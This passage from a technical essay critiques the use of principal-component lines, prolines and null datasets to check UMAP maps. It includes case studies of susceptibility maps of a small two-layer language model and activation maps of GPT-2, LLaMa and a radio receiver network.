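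A line also cannot show that an island is real. Compare the earlier pair of round clusters, whose centres are 20 units apart, with a continuous band that the layout has torn in two. In both maps, a PC1 line jumps from one island to the other. Some of its points may land in the gap because they have neighbours on both sides. Joining the line's points creates what looks like a bridge but contains no data. The analyst can distinguish the two cases only in the original space, where the middle of the line is more than 6 units from the nearest data point in the first case and has close neighbours in the second.

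Distances along a line are no more reliable than other distances in a map. Equal steps of t can appear longer in dense parts of the body than in sparse ones. Tick marks at each step would show this unevenness and make published lines easier to interpret.

### Why agreement with PC1 is expected

PCA and UMAP both use the same distances between rows, so a PC1 line that runs along the length of the body is not independent confirmation of either method. For any table, the share of variance that PC1 explains is also its share of the average squared distance between two rows, because the average squared difference between two rows' scores on a component is twice the variance of those scores. In Wang and colleagues' table, PC1 therefore accounts for 95.19% of the average squared distance between tokens. By the earlier step argument, UMAP should then place rows from opposite ends of PC1 at opposite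 ends of a body.

The circularity is clear in the Gaussian cloud, which has no structure beyond its covariance. A successful map of it would still have a long body with the PC1 line running along it. The agreement between line and body is therefore about as likely whether or not the network has further structure, so it is hardly evidence either way.

The comparison is still worth making because a failure would be informative. If the PC1 line runs across a long body or covers only part of it, the analyst may have used different scalings for PCA and UMAP, or the layout may have torn or folded the data. The body may also follow a curve that no single component describes.

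Lines along smaller components are a less circular test. UMAP's links join close neighbours, and the differences between close neighbours need not lie mainly along PC1. In the middle of the Gaussian cloud, a point's fifteen nearest neighbours fill a circle of radius 0.13, so the two axes contribute equally to those distances even though one has 36 times the variance. With sixteen columns, many directions may contribute, and the width of the body need not follow PC2. A PC2 line that crosses the body in a consistent direction is therefore a more interesting result than a PC1 line that runs along it. But the Gaussian cloud would also produce such a PC2 line, so the result still needs to be compared with artificial data.

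### Prolines and DimReader

Data visualization researchers had worked on the same problem for other methods. *Exploring Dimensionality Reductions with Forward and Backward Projections* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2017) introduced "prolines", which show how a point would move in a plot if one of its features changed. The tool takes a row from the dataset, replaces one feature's value with each of a series of evenly spaced values, places each altered row in the plot, and joins the resulting points into a line.

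*A Visual Interaction Framework for Dimensionality Reduction Based Data Exploration* (2018) describes how the tool marks the feature's usual range with thick coloured segments, which cover values within one standard deviation of the mean. Green marks values above the row's own value, and red marks values below it. The step between values is a multiple of the feature's standard deviation. Marking a principal-component line in the same way would show how much of it is extrapolation. In the Gaussian example, the thick part of the short line would run only from −1 to 1.

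Prolines also start from real rows, so an analyst can see whether a change has the same effect in different parts of the plot. But they vary one column at a time. When columns are strongly correlated, as in the susceptibility table, changing one alone soon produces a row unlike any in the data. Moving along PC1 changes the columns together and stays closer to real rows.

Cavallo and Demiralp tested their tool with twelve data scientists, and the results suggested that the interactions were intuitive and helped the users form hypotheses. This is evidence that people can use such lines, but the study did not test whether the hypotheses were right.

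*DimReader* (Faust, Glickenstein and Scheidegger, 2017) avoids extrapolation by computing how each point in the plot would move if its row changed by an infinitesimal amount in a chosen direction, which could be a principal component. The program computes these movements by automatic differentiation, which carries the derivative of every number through the calculation. It then fits a smooth surface whose slope matches the movements as closely as possible and draws the surface's contour lines. These are the ordinary straight grid lines for a linear projection and curved grid lines for a non-linear one.

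Each run shifts a random half of the rows, and the runs continue until every row has been shifted. Shifting all the rows at once would not change the plot, because these methods depend only on the differences between rows.

These curved grids exposed several artefacts in data of known shape. In a t-SNE plot of the Swiss roll, the grid lines were farther apart on the outside of a curve than on the inside, which suggests that t-SNE had bent the sheet. In a plot of two interlocked rings, points near a gap in one ring moved unusually slowly, a sign that t-SNE had torn the ring there.

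Faust and colleagues tested Isomap, locally linear embedding and t-SNE, but not UMAP, for which the derivative may work poorly. An infinitesimal change leaves every point's list of neighbours unchanged, apart from exact ties, and alters only the link weights. Damrich and Hamprecht found that UMAP's maps hardly depend on the exact weights. The derivative would therefore measure the effect of weight changes that matter little to the layout and miss the changes of neighbours that matter a lot. A line with finite steps does cross from one set of neighbours to the next.

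Computing time is another obstacle. For 1,000 points on an S-shaped surface, t-SNE took 90 seconds and the curved grid took 908 seconds on four processor cores. Faust and colleagues expected a more careful implementation to be perhaps ten times faster, but a table of 260,000 tokens would still take a lot of computation.

### Stronger versions of the test

A few additions make principal-component lines much more informative.

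**The line should end where the data end.** For each invented point, the analyst can compute the distance to its 15th neighbour in the original space and compare it with the same distance for real points. In the Gaussian example, about 99% of real points have their 15th neighbour within roughly 1.1 units. Points on the short line exceed this distance a little past 3, so the line should be dashed or left out from there on. This check also works for a ring or any other shape with an empty middle, unlike a check on the range of t.

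umap-learn has a built-in option for this, called disconnection_distance. Transform ignores neighbours beyond that distance, and a new point with none left gets no position at all. With ordinary straight-line distance, the default is infinite, so every point gets a position. But the setting also applies when UMAP makes the original map, where it may cut links between real outliers.

It helps to draw lines from several starting points, because a line through the mean tests only one path. Adding t·v to real rows from the head, middle and tail of the body shows whether PC2 runs across it everywhere. This matters for the map of Wang and colleagues, where word endings and induction tokens (the ones that complete a repeated word pair) were observed to separate mostly in the positive half of PC1. A PC2 line through the mean lies at the edge of that region.

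The line should start at a real row and move in short steps, or it will leave the data. Repeating the transform with a few random seeds also helps, since each point moves independently and small wiggles may be noise. uwot's guide mentions that added points can form odd rings when the dataset is small. Its author suspects that the random repulsion sometimes pushes a new point away from its true neighbours.

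**Colouring the real points by their scores** needs no invented points and covers the whole map. If PC1 runs along the body, its scores should change gradually from one end to the other. A reversal in the middle would suggest a fold. The analyst can also divide the map into small cells and calculate what share of the variance in a component's scores lies between cells. A share near 100% means position in the map nearly determines the score, and a share near zero means rows with high and low scores are mixed together within cells.

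Faust and colleagues point out that colours and movements give different kinds of information. If someone replaced the projection with a table that listed a position for every row, the colours would stay the same, but changing a row would no longer move its point. Colours therefore show where the values are in the map, but not how the algorithm responds to a change. They are enough to decide whether a body runs along PC1, and they are the better first check.

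**Compare with a null dataset of equal covariance.** To make an artificial table like those described earlier, the analyst builds each row from the components of the real table:

x = mean + √λ₁·z₁·v₁ + √λ₂·z₂·v₂ + …

Here λⱼ is the variance along component vⱼ, and the z's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The analyst then runs UMAP on the new table and draws the same lines in the resulting map. If they look the same as in the real map, the covariance alone explains them. With 100 such tables, the analyst can compare the maps numerically, for example by the rank correlation between PC1 score and position along the body.

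A stricter null also keeps the exact distribution of scores on each component, including any gaps or long tails. To build it, the analyst shuffles each column of the PC score table separately, so that each row gets its PC1 score from one token, its PC2 score from another, and so on. The covariance barely changes because scores on different components were already uncorrelated, but the shuffling removes any further relation between components, such as a group of tokens that combines a high PC2 score with a low PC4 score. If an island appears in the real map but in neither kind of null, such a relation probably caused it. If the island still appears after the shuffling, the distribution of a single component may be enough to explain it.

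### When the component itself misleads

None of these checks test the components themselves, and PCA can also produce artefacts. Shinn (2023) describes one in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. If the data are smooth in time or space, or contain the same signal shifted to different positions, the components can look like waves even though nothing in the data oscillates.

Suppose each row records a single pulse that arrives at a random time, and the columns are successive moments. The covariance of two columns then depends mainly on how far apart they are in time, and the eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are close to sine and cosine waves. Someone who looked only at the components could wrongly conclude that the system had several rhythms. The same mistake is possible with model internals recorded over training steps or token positions. The columns of the susceptibility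 table are attention heads, which have no natural order, so a wave across them would have no meaning.

A related artefact can affect any table whose rows lie along a curve. In the voting model described earlier, members at both extremes score high on PC2 and members in the middle score low. The positive end of a PC2 line would be equally close to both extremes, and transform could place it halfway between the two ends of the thread, where no members lie. An analyst can spot the problem by plotting PC2 scores against PC1 scores and looking for a parabola.

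Principal components must also be at right angles to each other, even when the mechanisms inside a network are not. Suppose two independent mechanisms of equal strength push the vectors in directions 45° apart. PC1 points halfway between them and explains 85% of the variance, and PC2 explains the other 15%. Neither component matches a mechanism, and a reader could wrongly infer from the percentages that one influence is strong and the other weak. A line along PC1 can therefore follow the map closely without corresponding to any single mechanism in the network.

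A single extreme row can create a component too. In a table of 10,000 rows with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, one row 200 units from the rest adds 4 to the variance in that direction, so PC1 points toward it. A line drawn along PC1 passes beyond the other rows about 4 units from their center, and nearly all of the line collapses onto the edge of the main body of points in the map.

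Finally, when two components have similar variances, a new sample can rotate them into each other. For independent Gaussian rows, the typical error in their direction is about

√(λ₁λ₂/n) / |λ₁ − λ₂|

radians, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two variances and n is the number of rows. PC4 and PC5 in the table of Wang and colleagues explain 0.33% and 0.28% of the variance. With 1,000 rows, the error would be about 11°, and with 260,000 it would be less than 1°. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so the real error is probably larger. A change in the mix of texts could also turn the components, however many rows there are. To test for this, an analyst can leave out one text collection at a time, recompute the components, and draw all the resulting lines in the same map.

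## Case study: susceptibility maps of a small language model

The four most important features of Wang and colleagues' map are the long body, a thickening of that body partway through training, a fin of spacing tokens, and a streak of numbers. The black lines follow PC1 and PC2, so they cannot be used to check the fin or the streak, which depend on components that each explain less than 1% of the variance.

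### What a susceptibility measures

Each row of the table belongs to a context and the token that follows it, and each column belongs to an attention head. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced the number in each cell. To estimate it, they make many small changes to the weights of one head and track the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The susceptibility of a head to a token y in a context x is

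χ = −Cov( L(w) − L(w\*), ℓ(w) − L(w) )

Here w\* stands for the trained weights, w for the changed weights, L for the average loss over all text, and ℓ for the loss on y in that context. The first quantity is the damage a change does to the model overall. The second is the loss on y relative to the average.

Suppose three changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the relative loss on y by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The covariance is 0.00067, so the susceptibility is −0.00067. The changes that hurt the model most also hurt its prediction of y most, which suggests that the head helps to predict y. Wang and colleagues call this expression. If the relative loss on y had fallen by the same amounts, the susceptibility would be +0.00067. They call this suppression, where the head seems to lower the probability of y, perhaps because it raises the probability of another token.

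The changes to the weights are random, but small and harmless ones are more likely. Their probability is proportional to

exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w\*|² )

with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. The second term alone would let each weight vary with a standard deviation of about 0.06. To draw from this distribution, Wang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise, and take 100 draws from each of four runs.

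Baker and colleagues prove that this covariance is proportional to the rate at which the expected damage changes when the pair (x, y) gets more weight in the data, so they describe it as a response. They can use it to estimate the effect of a change in the data without retraining the model.

### The model and its maps

The model comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It has about 3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It has two layers of eight attention heads each, and none of the other processing layers that language models normally have. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so "wavelength" is split into "wa", "vel" and "ength", and many spaces are separate tokens.

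Hoogland and colleagues divided the model's training into five stages. The model learns common pairs of tokens in the first stage and longer sequences in the second. Heads that attend to the previous token form in the third stage, and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, form in the fourth. They found no main change in the fifth.

Wang and colleagues mapped the model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, at or near the ends of the first, third, fourth and fifth stages. They standardized each checkpoint's table separately. Susceptibilities grow greatly during training, but standardizing removes that growth, so the maps can only show changes in the relative arrangement of the tokens.

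The maps are three-dimensional. The main figure shows one flat view of the final map, and an appendix shows the other two. A body that looks thin in one view may be broad in another. The PC2 line runs across one of the body's two widths, and no line marks what varies across the other.

In the paper's anatomical terms, the positive end of PC1 is the head and the negative end is the tail. The positive end of PC2 is the back and the negative end is the belly.

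### The long body

PC1's share of the variance falls from 98.81% at step 900 to 95.19% at the end of training. At step 900, all the other components together account for 1.19%, so the standard deviation along PC1 is at least nine times that along PC2. By the end, PC2 accounts for 2.62% and the ratio is about six. If the bodies in the UMAP plots roughly follow these proportions, the body at step 900 should be more slender than the final one, as it is in the published maps.

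All sixteen heads contribute to PC1 with the same sign, so a token's PC1 score is close to its average standardized susceptibility. Baker and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed each layer separately, with PC1 explaining 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. They also ran a PCA on susceptibilities to whole text collections over the course of training. The first component, which they call a "uniform mode", again involved all the heads and explained 85.78% of the variance.

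Word endings, closing brackets and tokens that complete a repeated pair tend to score high on PC1, while spaces and the starts of words score low. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

The scores show this order more reliably than the map's colours. Wang and colleagues describe word starts as lying towards the head of the final map in one passage, but write in another that word starts moved to the tail during training. Word starts make up 30.2% of the most extreme 1% of tokens on the negative side of PC1, which supports placing them at the tail.

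The long body therefore reflects a real property of the table, which is that the heads' susceptibilities rise and fall together. But part of that agreement may come from the definition of susceptibility. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. When Baker and colleagues compute it, they take one of those averages, the relative loss on y, over changes to the whole network and not just to the head in question. If D is the overall damage and g is the relative loss on y, their formula is equivalent to

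χ = −Cov_head(D, g) + mean_head(D) · [ mean_all(g) − mean_head(g) ]

where "head" marks averages over changes to one head and "all" marks averages over changes to all the weights. The value of mean_all(g) depends on the token but is the same for every head.

Suppose that changing one head alone hardly moves g, while changing the whole network moves it by 0.3 for one token and by −0.1 for another. If one head's average damage is 0.02 and another's is 0.05, the second part of the formula gives the two tokens 0.006 and −0.002 in the first head's column, and 0.015 and −0.005 in the second head's. Standardizing makes these columns identical. If this part of the formula were large for all sixteen heads, PC1 would be uniform and would explain nearly all the variance, even if the heads did quite different things.

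It would also change what the sign means. The second part is positive for tokens whose predictions worsen more than average when the whole network is disturbed. Word endings probably belong to this group, since "ength" is almost certain after "wa" and "vel", and disturbing the network can greatly reduce that certainty. A high score on PC1 might then mark a prediction that depends heavily on the network, which is nearly the opposite of one that the network suppresses.

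Neither paper reports the size of the two parts, so this remains a possibility. It would be easy to test by taking all the averages over changes to the one head and rerunning PCA. If PC1's share stayed near 95%, the uniform mode would reflect how the heads themselves behave.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is a later clustering study of a larger model. It subtracts each token's average across heads to remove the uniform mode before looking for groups.

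### Induction heads and the thicker body

Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the body thickens from belly to back, and the tokens that complete a repeated pair separate from the word endings. Wang and colleagues attribute both changes to the formation of the induction circuit.

This circuit lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Byron" and later "Ada" appears again. A previous-token head in the first layer has already stored, at the position of "Byron", the information that the preceding token was "Ada". An induction head in the second layer attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, so it attends to "Byron" and raises the probability that "Byron" comes next.

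In the maps, a token counts as an induction token if it completes a pair of tokens that occurred earlier in the context and the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general. Pairs that include very common tokens, such as commas or "the", do not count.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) had already identified the heads in this circuit without using susceptibilities. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, they sorted the model's heads by what each one attends to. Heads are written as layer:head, with both counts starting at 0. The previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4, head 0:5 attends to the current token, and the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7. Most of the remaining heads help to predict common sequences of several tokens.

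PC2 recovers this classification well when Baker and colleagues analyse each layer separately. Its weights are positive for heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in the first layer and 1:6 and 1:7 in the second, and negative for all the others. PC2 must have weights of both signs, because it is at right angles to a nearly uniform PC1 and so its weights add up to about zero. But there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so it would be quite a coincidence for the signs to match the classification in both layers. The pattern also holds in three more training runs, in which other heads form the circuit.

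The match partly depends on how Wang and colleagues define the induction circuit. They include a current-token head, which the standard description does not. The match in the second layer does not depend on this choice.

The PC2 line in the map comes from all sixteen heads together, and there the match is looser. The weights are mostly positive in the first layer, where they are largest for the previous-token and current-token heads, and mostly negative in the second, where they are least negative for the induction heads. The line therefore mixes the contrast between the layers with the contrast between the circuit and the other heads. A line from the average of the eleven other heads to the average of the five circuit heads would test the proposed explanation more directly.

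The thickening can be measured without the UMAP plot. Among induction tokens alone, PC2's share of the variance rises from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. (The 2.62% given earlier is PC2's share among all tokens at the end of training, so it is not comparable.) If the spread of induction tokens in all other directions stayed the same, this rise would mean that their standard deviation along PC2 grew by a factor of 1.7. A shrinking spread along PC1 could also raise the share, but Wang and colleagues' plots of PC2 scores at each checkpoint show the induction tokens spreading out along PC2 relative to the other tokens.

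The timing also fits. The average susceptibility to induction patterns rises slowly from around step 2,000 and quickly from shortly before step 10,000. Separate measures of the circuit, based on what the heads attend to and how well the model uses earlier text, change mostly in the fourth stage.

The interpretation in terms of expression and suppression is less certain. Wang and colleagues write that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns while the rest of the network tends to suppress them. By their own rule, induction heads should then have negative susceptibility to these patterns. But *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), a follow-up on the same model, reports that the raw averages for induction patterns are positive for all heads and differ only in magnitude. An extra positive term shared by all the heads, like the one in the formula above, would produce this result.

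### Retraining without induction tokens

Wang and Murfet also tested the link between PC2 and the induction circuit by training new models with the same architecture. They computed PC2 scores for a large sample of the training text, then multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 for tokens with strongly negative scores, which are mostly induction tokens. With a factor of 0, the model learns nothing from predicting those tokens. They trained four models for each factor, for about 20,000 steps.

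With a factor of 0, induction heads barely formed. With factors of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and more strongly. The table gives the explained variance, in per cent, for the first model of each kind and for two measurements of the original model.

| Model | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 | PC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as measured by Wang and colleagues | 95.19 | 2.62 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
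| Original, as measured by Wang and Murfet | 95.75 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Retrained, factor 1 | 94.13 | 2.96 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Retrained, factor 0 | 97.07 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Retrained, factor 2 | 94.48 | 2.88 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Retrained, factor 4 | 95.84 | 2.16 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The first two rows differ because Wang and Murfet used smaller steps and more draws to estimate the susceptibilities, which moved PC2's share by about 0.4 percentage points. Removing induction tokens lowered it from 2.96% to 0.98%, a change five times as large, so sampling is unlikely to explain the drop.

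PC2 shrank, which is not very surprising, since the experimenters chose the tokens by their PC2 scores. The induction heads also disappeared, which is stronger evidence because Wang and Murfet detected those heads by their attention patterns, not by PCA. But the intervention also changed the susceptibilities to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and this model had the highest loss of the four kinds.

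The last row of the table gives a reason not to use PC2's share as a measure of the circuit's strength. Models trained with a factor of 4 often had three induction heads, while those trained with a factor of 1 typically had one. Yet PC2's share is lower with a factor of 4 (2.16%) than with a factor of 1 (2.96%). The thickness of the body in a map would be an equally poor measure.

### The spacing fin

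At step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens is separate from the body. By step 17,500, it has joined the tail side of the body. By the end of training, it is also attached on the head side and sticks out like a fin. Wang and colleagues consider this "spacing fin" their main discovery because nobody had described such a structure in the model before.

About 42,000 of the 260,000 tokens are spacing tokens, which include spaces, tabs and line breaks. The ones in the fin follow a run of other spacing tokens, as happens in indented code. The runs get longer on average towards the fin's outer rim, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces.

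None of this can be checked with the PC1 and PC2 lines. When Wang and colleagues plotted the first three components directly, the fin's tokens formed a dense cluster inside the head. They conclude that the information separating the fin lies in PC4 and beyond. PC4 holds 0.33% of a total variance of 16, or about 0.05, and no direction outside the first three components can have more. This limits how far the fin can stick out in the original space. If the fin contained 2% of the tokens, for example, their average position outside the first three components could differ from that of the other tokens by at most about 1.6 units, compared with a standard deviation of 3.9 units along PC1.

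The better evidence for the fin comes from the susceptibilities themselves. For each head, Wang and colleagues averaged the susceptibilities of spacing tokens with at least a given number of spacing tokens before them, and raised that number from 1 to 80. The averages shift as the runs get longer, so the order along the fin is also present in the original space. (Because each group contains all the groups with longer runs, the averages change more smoothly than they would for separate groups.)

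The size of the fin means much less. Tokens deep inside a run of spaces have almost identical recent contexts, so their susceptibility vectors are probably very similar. UMAP tends to spread out such dense regions, and the fin's tokens formed the densest visible cluster of spacing tokens in the PCA plot. The number of these tokens depends on how much code is in the sample and on the tokenizer's vocabulary, which splits long runs into separate spaces. Wang and colleagues mention that the tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent.

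They suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads, though they have not found the mechanism. An ordered fin does not require counting, because a head that averages over the last hundred tokens would respond more strongly as spaces fill that window, whether or not the spaces formed an unbroken run. One could separate the two explanations by comparing contexts with the same number of spaces, some in one run and some interrupted by other tokens.

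Wang and Murfet tried to remove the fin by changing the training data. They replaced every run of spaces with a single space, trained a new model, and mapped its susceptibilities on the original text. In the new map, the tokens that had made up the fin were spread out towards the tail. The mapped text still contained the long runs, so the change must come from the model or the layout, and a map alone cannot rule out the layout. The new model's loss was slightly higher than the original model's on the original text but nearly the same on text without the runs, so it seems to have lost little apart from its handling of those runs.

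They also tried to produce a new fin by replacing half of the closing curly brackets in the training text, each with a run of 1 to 50 such brackets. The map of the resulting model has a second fin, which extends from the head and consists of brackets ordered by how many came before.

This second result is weaker than it looks because Wang and Murfet mapped the new model on the modified text. The original map could not have shown a fin of long bracket runs, since it was made from text that contained few or none. Mapping the original model on the modified text would show whether the fin comes from the training or just from the new tokens in the sample.

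### The streak of numbers

A streak of numeric tokens runs lengthwise along the middle of the body. Among the principal components, it shows up only in PC5, which has a small standard deviation of about 0.2 units. A PC5 line through the map might help to check the streak, but Wang and colleagues drew lines only for PC1 and PC2.

They do give evidence from outside the map. For each component, they list the kinds of token with the most extreme scores, averaged over ten independent samples of 20,000 tokens from each text collection. Numbers have some of the most extreme scores on PC5, so the streak is not purely a product of the layout.

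The meaning of the streak is less clear. Most of the numbers in it come from a collection of mathematics questions, which supplies one-thirteenth of the table, so PC5 might separate mathematics questions from other text rather than numbers from other tokens. An analyst could check whether numbers in legal opinions or emails also lie in the streak, or remove the mathematics questions and see whether numbers still stand out on any component.

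Several other streaks consist of a single token or a few closely related ones. One contains only "the", another "to" and "and", a third tabs, and a fourth capitalized words that begin a sentence. Tokens of the same type may lie together simply because the loss on a given token, such as "the", reacts in much the same way wherever it occurs.

But context can also divide a single token into groups, and a histogram is enough to show it. Baker and colleagues found that, in scientific papers, the susceptibilities of head 0:0 to the token "to" have two separate peaks. The positive peak comes from the ordinary English word, and the negative one comes from typesetting commands that contain the same letters. The gap between them is easier to trust than a gap in a map, because it appears in a single column of the table, before UMAP is applied.

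### Changing the settings and the training run

Wang and colleagues took more care over UMAP's settings than is usual for such maps. They varied n_neighbors from 15 to 1,000. For the largest value they kept only one token in eight, so each neighbourhood covered the same share of the data as 8,000 neighbours would in the full table. They dismissed any feature that did not appear in all the maps. Changing min_dist between 0 and 0.5 made no substantial difference.

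The sweep is good evidence that the features do not come from small lumps in the sample. With 8,000 neighbours, each neighbourhood holds 3% of the data, compared with 0.02% at the published setting of 45. The sweep is less informative about the detached spacing tokens at step 9,000, because Wang and colleagues specifically mention only that the gap survives an increase from 45 to 125. The sweep also does not test for effects of density, because a region with four times as many tokens remains denser at every value of n_neighbors.

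They also give maps, average susceptibilities for each kind of token, and PCA weights for three more models, which they studied less closely than the first. These models were trained on the same data, but in a different order and from different random starting weights. All four final maps have a long body, similar stripes and a spacing fin. The table shows the differences.

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads | Do spacing tokens detach during training? |
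|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 | No |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | No |

Detachment is therefore not necessary for the fin to grow. Wang and colleagues do not know why the runs differ. They compared the runs at the same four checkpoints, but the stages end at slightly different times in each run, so they could have missed a brief detachment between checkpoints.

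The researchers find it striking that models with different induction heads share a "body plan". This is partly because UMAP uses only the distances between rows, and swapping two columns of a table leaves every distance unchanged. Two models that divide the same work among their heads in a different order should therefore have similar maps. The similarity still shows that the four models respond to tokens in similar ways, and it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But it could also come from something all four share, such as the choice of texts, the tokenizer, the definition of susceptibility or UMAP itself.

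Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is very small, that UMAP can distort large distances, and that another tokenizer might produce different structures. They argue that their main findings still hold because they concern large features that depend on which points are near each other. That argument is fair for the stripes and the grouping of spacing tokens, but it does not apply to the length or thickness of the body, for which the explained variances are better evidence.

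Baker and colleagues note that successive draws from the sampling procedure are correlated and that the effect of the procedure's settings on the estimates is poorly understood. These problems affect the data before UMAP is applied. The re-measured variances in the table above are reassuring, at least about the sizes of the first five components.

Wang and colleagues do not say how far the black lines extend, which a reader would need to know to judge them, especially the PC2 line. The standard deviation along PC2 is only about 0.65 units, so if they used one range for both lines, chosen to span the data along PC1, most of the PC2 line would lie beyond the data, like the short line in the earlier Gaussian example.

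The paper also doesn't report UMAP's starting layout, how many nearest neighbours the map preserves, or a map of artificial data with the same covariance. Adding the artificial data would take little compute, because it needs no new susceptibilities. A fresh sample of tokens would take more. Wang and Murfet estimate that the susceptibilities for one map require about 40 million forward passes through the model, nearly three times the compute used to train it.

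## Maps of activations and learned features

Other researchers have mapped activations and the feature directions of sparse autoencoders. These datasets usually have hundreds or thousands of columns, compared with sixteen in the susceptibility table. A single dominant component is less likely to explain the shapes in these maps. The analyst still has to ask what the points are, what shape appeared, and whether evidence from outside the map confirms it.

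### Attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 and LLaMa

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, mapped activations from GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, two older language models, as they processed books published before 1919. Each block of these models has an attention component and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total. Ning and colleagues recorded the outputs of the middle blocks before the addition. (The paper names GPT-2 Large but describes twelve blocks, which is the number in the smallest GPT-2.)

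The researchers fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors, then used its `transform` method to place 500,000 others on the map. They used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In every run, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs occupied separate regions of the map.

PCA shows the same separation, both with the original vectors and with vectors scaled to length 1, so UMAP did not create it. The PCA plots show less scatter than the individual vectors have, though, because each point is an average over all the texts. Averaging 64 independent texts, the number used for LLaMa, shrinks random scatter by a factor of eight, which could make two overlapping clouds look separate. The UMAP maps show individual vectors, so they avoid this effect. A linear classifier trained on individual vectors and tested on new texts would measure how well the two kinds of output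 separate, but the paper does not report one.

Ning and colleagues switched to PCA alone to study the effect of a token's position in the text, because they did not trust UMAP to preserve geometric shapes. GPT-2's positions form a helix, and a clear pattern appears in all fifteen pairings of the first six components. LLaMa's early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud. The tail could come from the way LLaMa encodes position or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the number of previous tokens grows, and the plots cannot distinguish these explanations.

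### Outliers that crush the picture

Some of the LLaMa maps had a few points so far from the rest that everything else shrank into a small area. Three of the six maps in the paper's appendix have such outliers. When Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000, extreme outliers appeared nearly every time, although they plotted 500,000 points in both cases.

They ruled out several causes. Very long vectors could not be the cause, because cosine distance ignores length. Vectors of almost zero length can point in arbitrary directions, but none were that short: the minimum length was 0.87 and the median was 5.73. Plotting the same points they had used for fitting made no noticeable difference, and they spent a full day changing UMAP's settings without removing the problem.

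They then took one map and searched the first 15 of the 64 texts by hand for outliers. Thirteen had none. One had a single outlier among its 90,068 vectors, the output of one MLP at a full stop in a recipe for Russian pancakes. The remaining text had 137, all from the attention component of block 19, and 134 of these belonged to a vertical bar. Other vertical bars in the text were not outliers.

The outlying vertical bars had cosine similarities of about 0.9 with one another. One of them had a similarity of only 0.08 with the full stop in the recipe, which means their vectors were nearly at right angles, yet the two appeared at almost the same spot in the map. Outliers that lie close together in a map may therefore have very different vectors.

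Ning and colleagues suspect that a few rare vectors cause the problem whenever the fitting sample includes them. This explanation is consistent with the sampling odds. There are about 5.8 million vectors, so each has a 1.7% chance of being in a sample of 100,000 and an 8.7% chance of being in a sample of 500,000. If 40 vectors could each trigger the problem, it would occur in about half of the smaller fits and 97% of the larger ones.

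But it is unclear how one vector could do this, since by the earlier calculation even a very remote point should stay close to the body. A small group of similar vectors is a more likely cause. On average, a sample of 100,000 would contain two or three of the 137 outliers from the second text, and most of their neighbours would have to be other points. A sample of 500,000 would contain about twelve. At k = 15, twelve similar vectors can supply most of one another's neighbours, so the group could lose most of its links to the body and drift away. Counting the links between the outliers and the other points in the neighbour graph would test this.

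### A radio receiver's activations in 1,176 pieces

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups in the activations of DeepRx, a neural network that recovers transmitted bits from a noisy radio signal. They simulated 40,000 signals and summarized one layer's activations for each signal as a vector. They then clustered the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves the remaining points out. They ran it both on the original vectors and after UMAP had reduced them to 5, 10 or 15 dimensions.

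The table compares two runs on the network's last layer that differ only in whether UMAP was applied first. Persistence is HDBSCAN's measure of how well defined a group is.

| | After UMAP to five dimensions | Without UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1,176 | 139 |
| Signals in a group | 23,617 | 18,580 |
| Signals left out | 16,383 | 21,420 |
| Average signals per group | 20 | 134 |
| Mean persistence | 0.033 | 0.0015 |

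UMAP placed about 5,000 more signals in groups, but Tuononen and colleagues found no clear physical meaning in the resulting 1,176 groups. The 139 groups found without UMAP were easier to interpret, as some had low signal-to-noise ratios (signal strength relative to noise) and others had high ones. The researchers suspect that UMAP split up data that belonged together. They compared the groups by looking at plots and do not report a measure of how well either set matches the signal-to-noise ratio.

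Mean persistence is about twenty times higher for the groups without physical meaning. HDBSCAN computes persistence from UMAP's coordinates, so a high value, like a high silhouette score in a map, is not evidence of groups in the original space.

The number of groups could also change abruptly with the minimum group size. With an older way of summarizing the activations, there were 613 groups after UMAP at a minimum size of 9, 2 at 11, 251 at 17, and 2 again at 19. Without UMAP, the number fell steadily from 107 to 42 over the same range.

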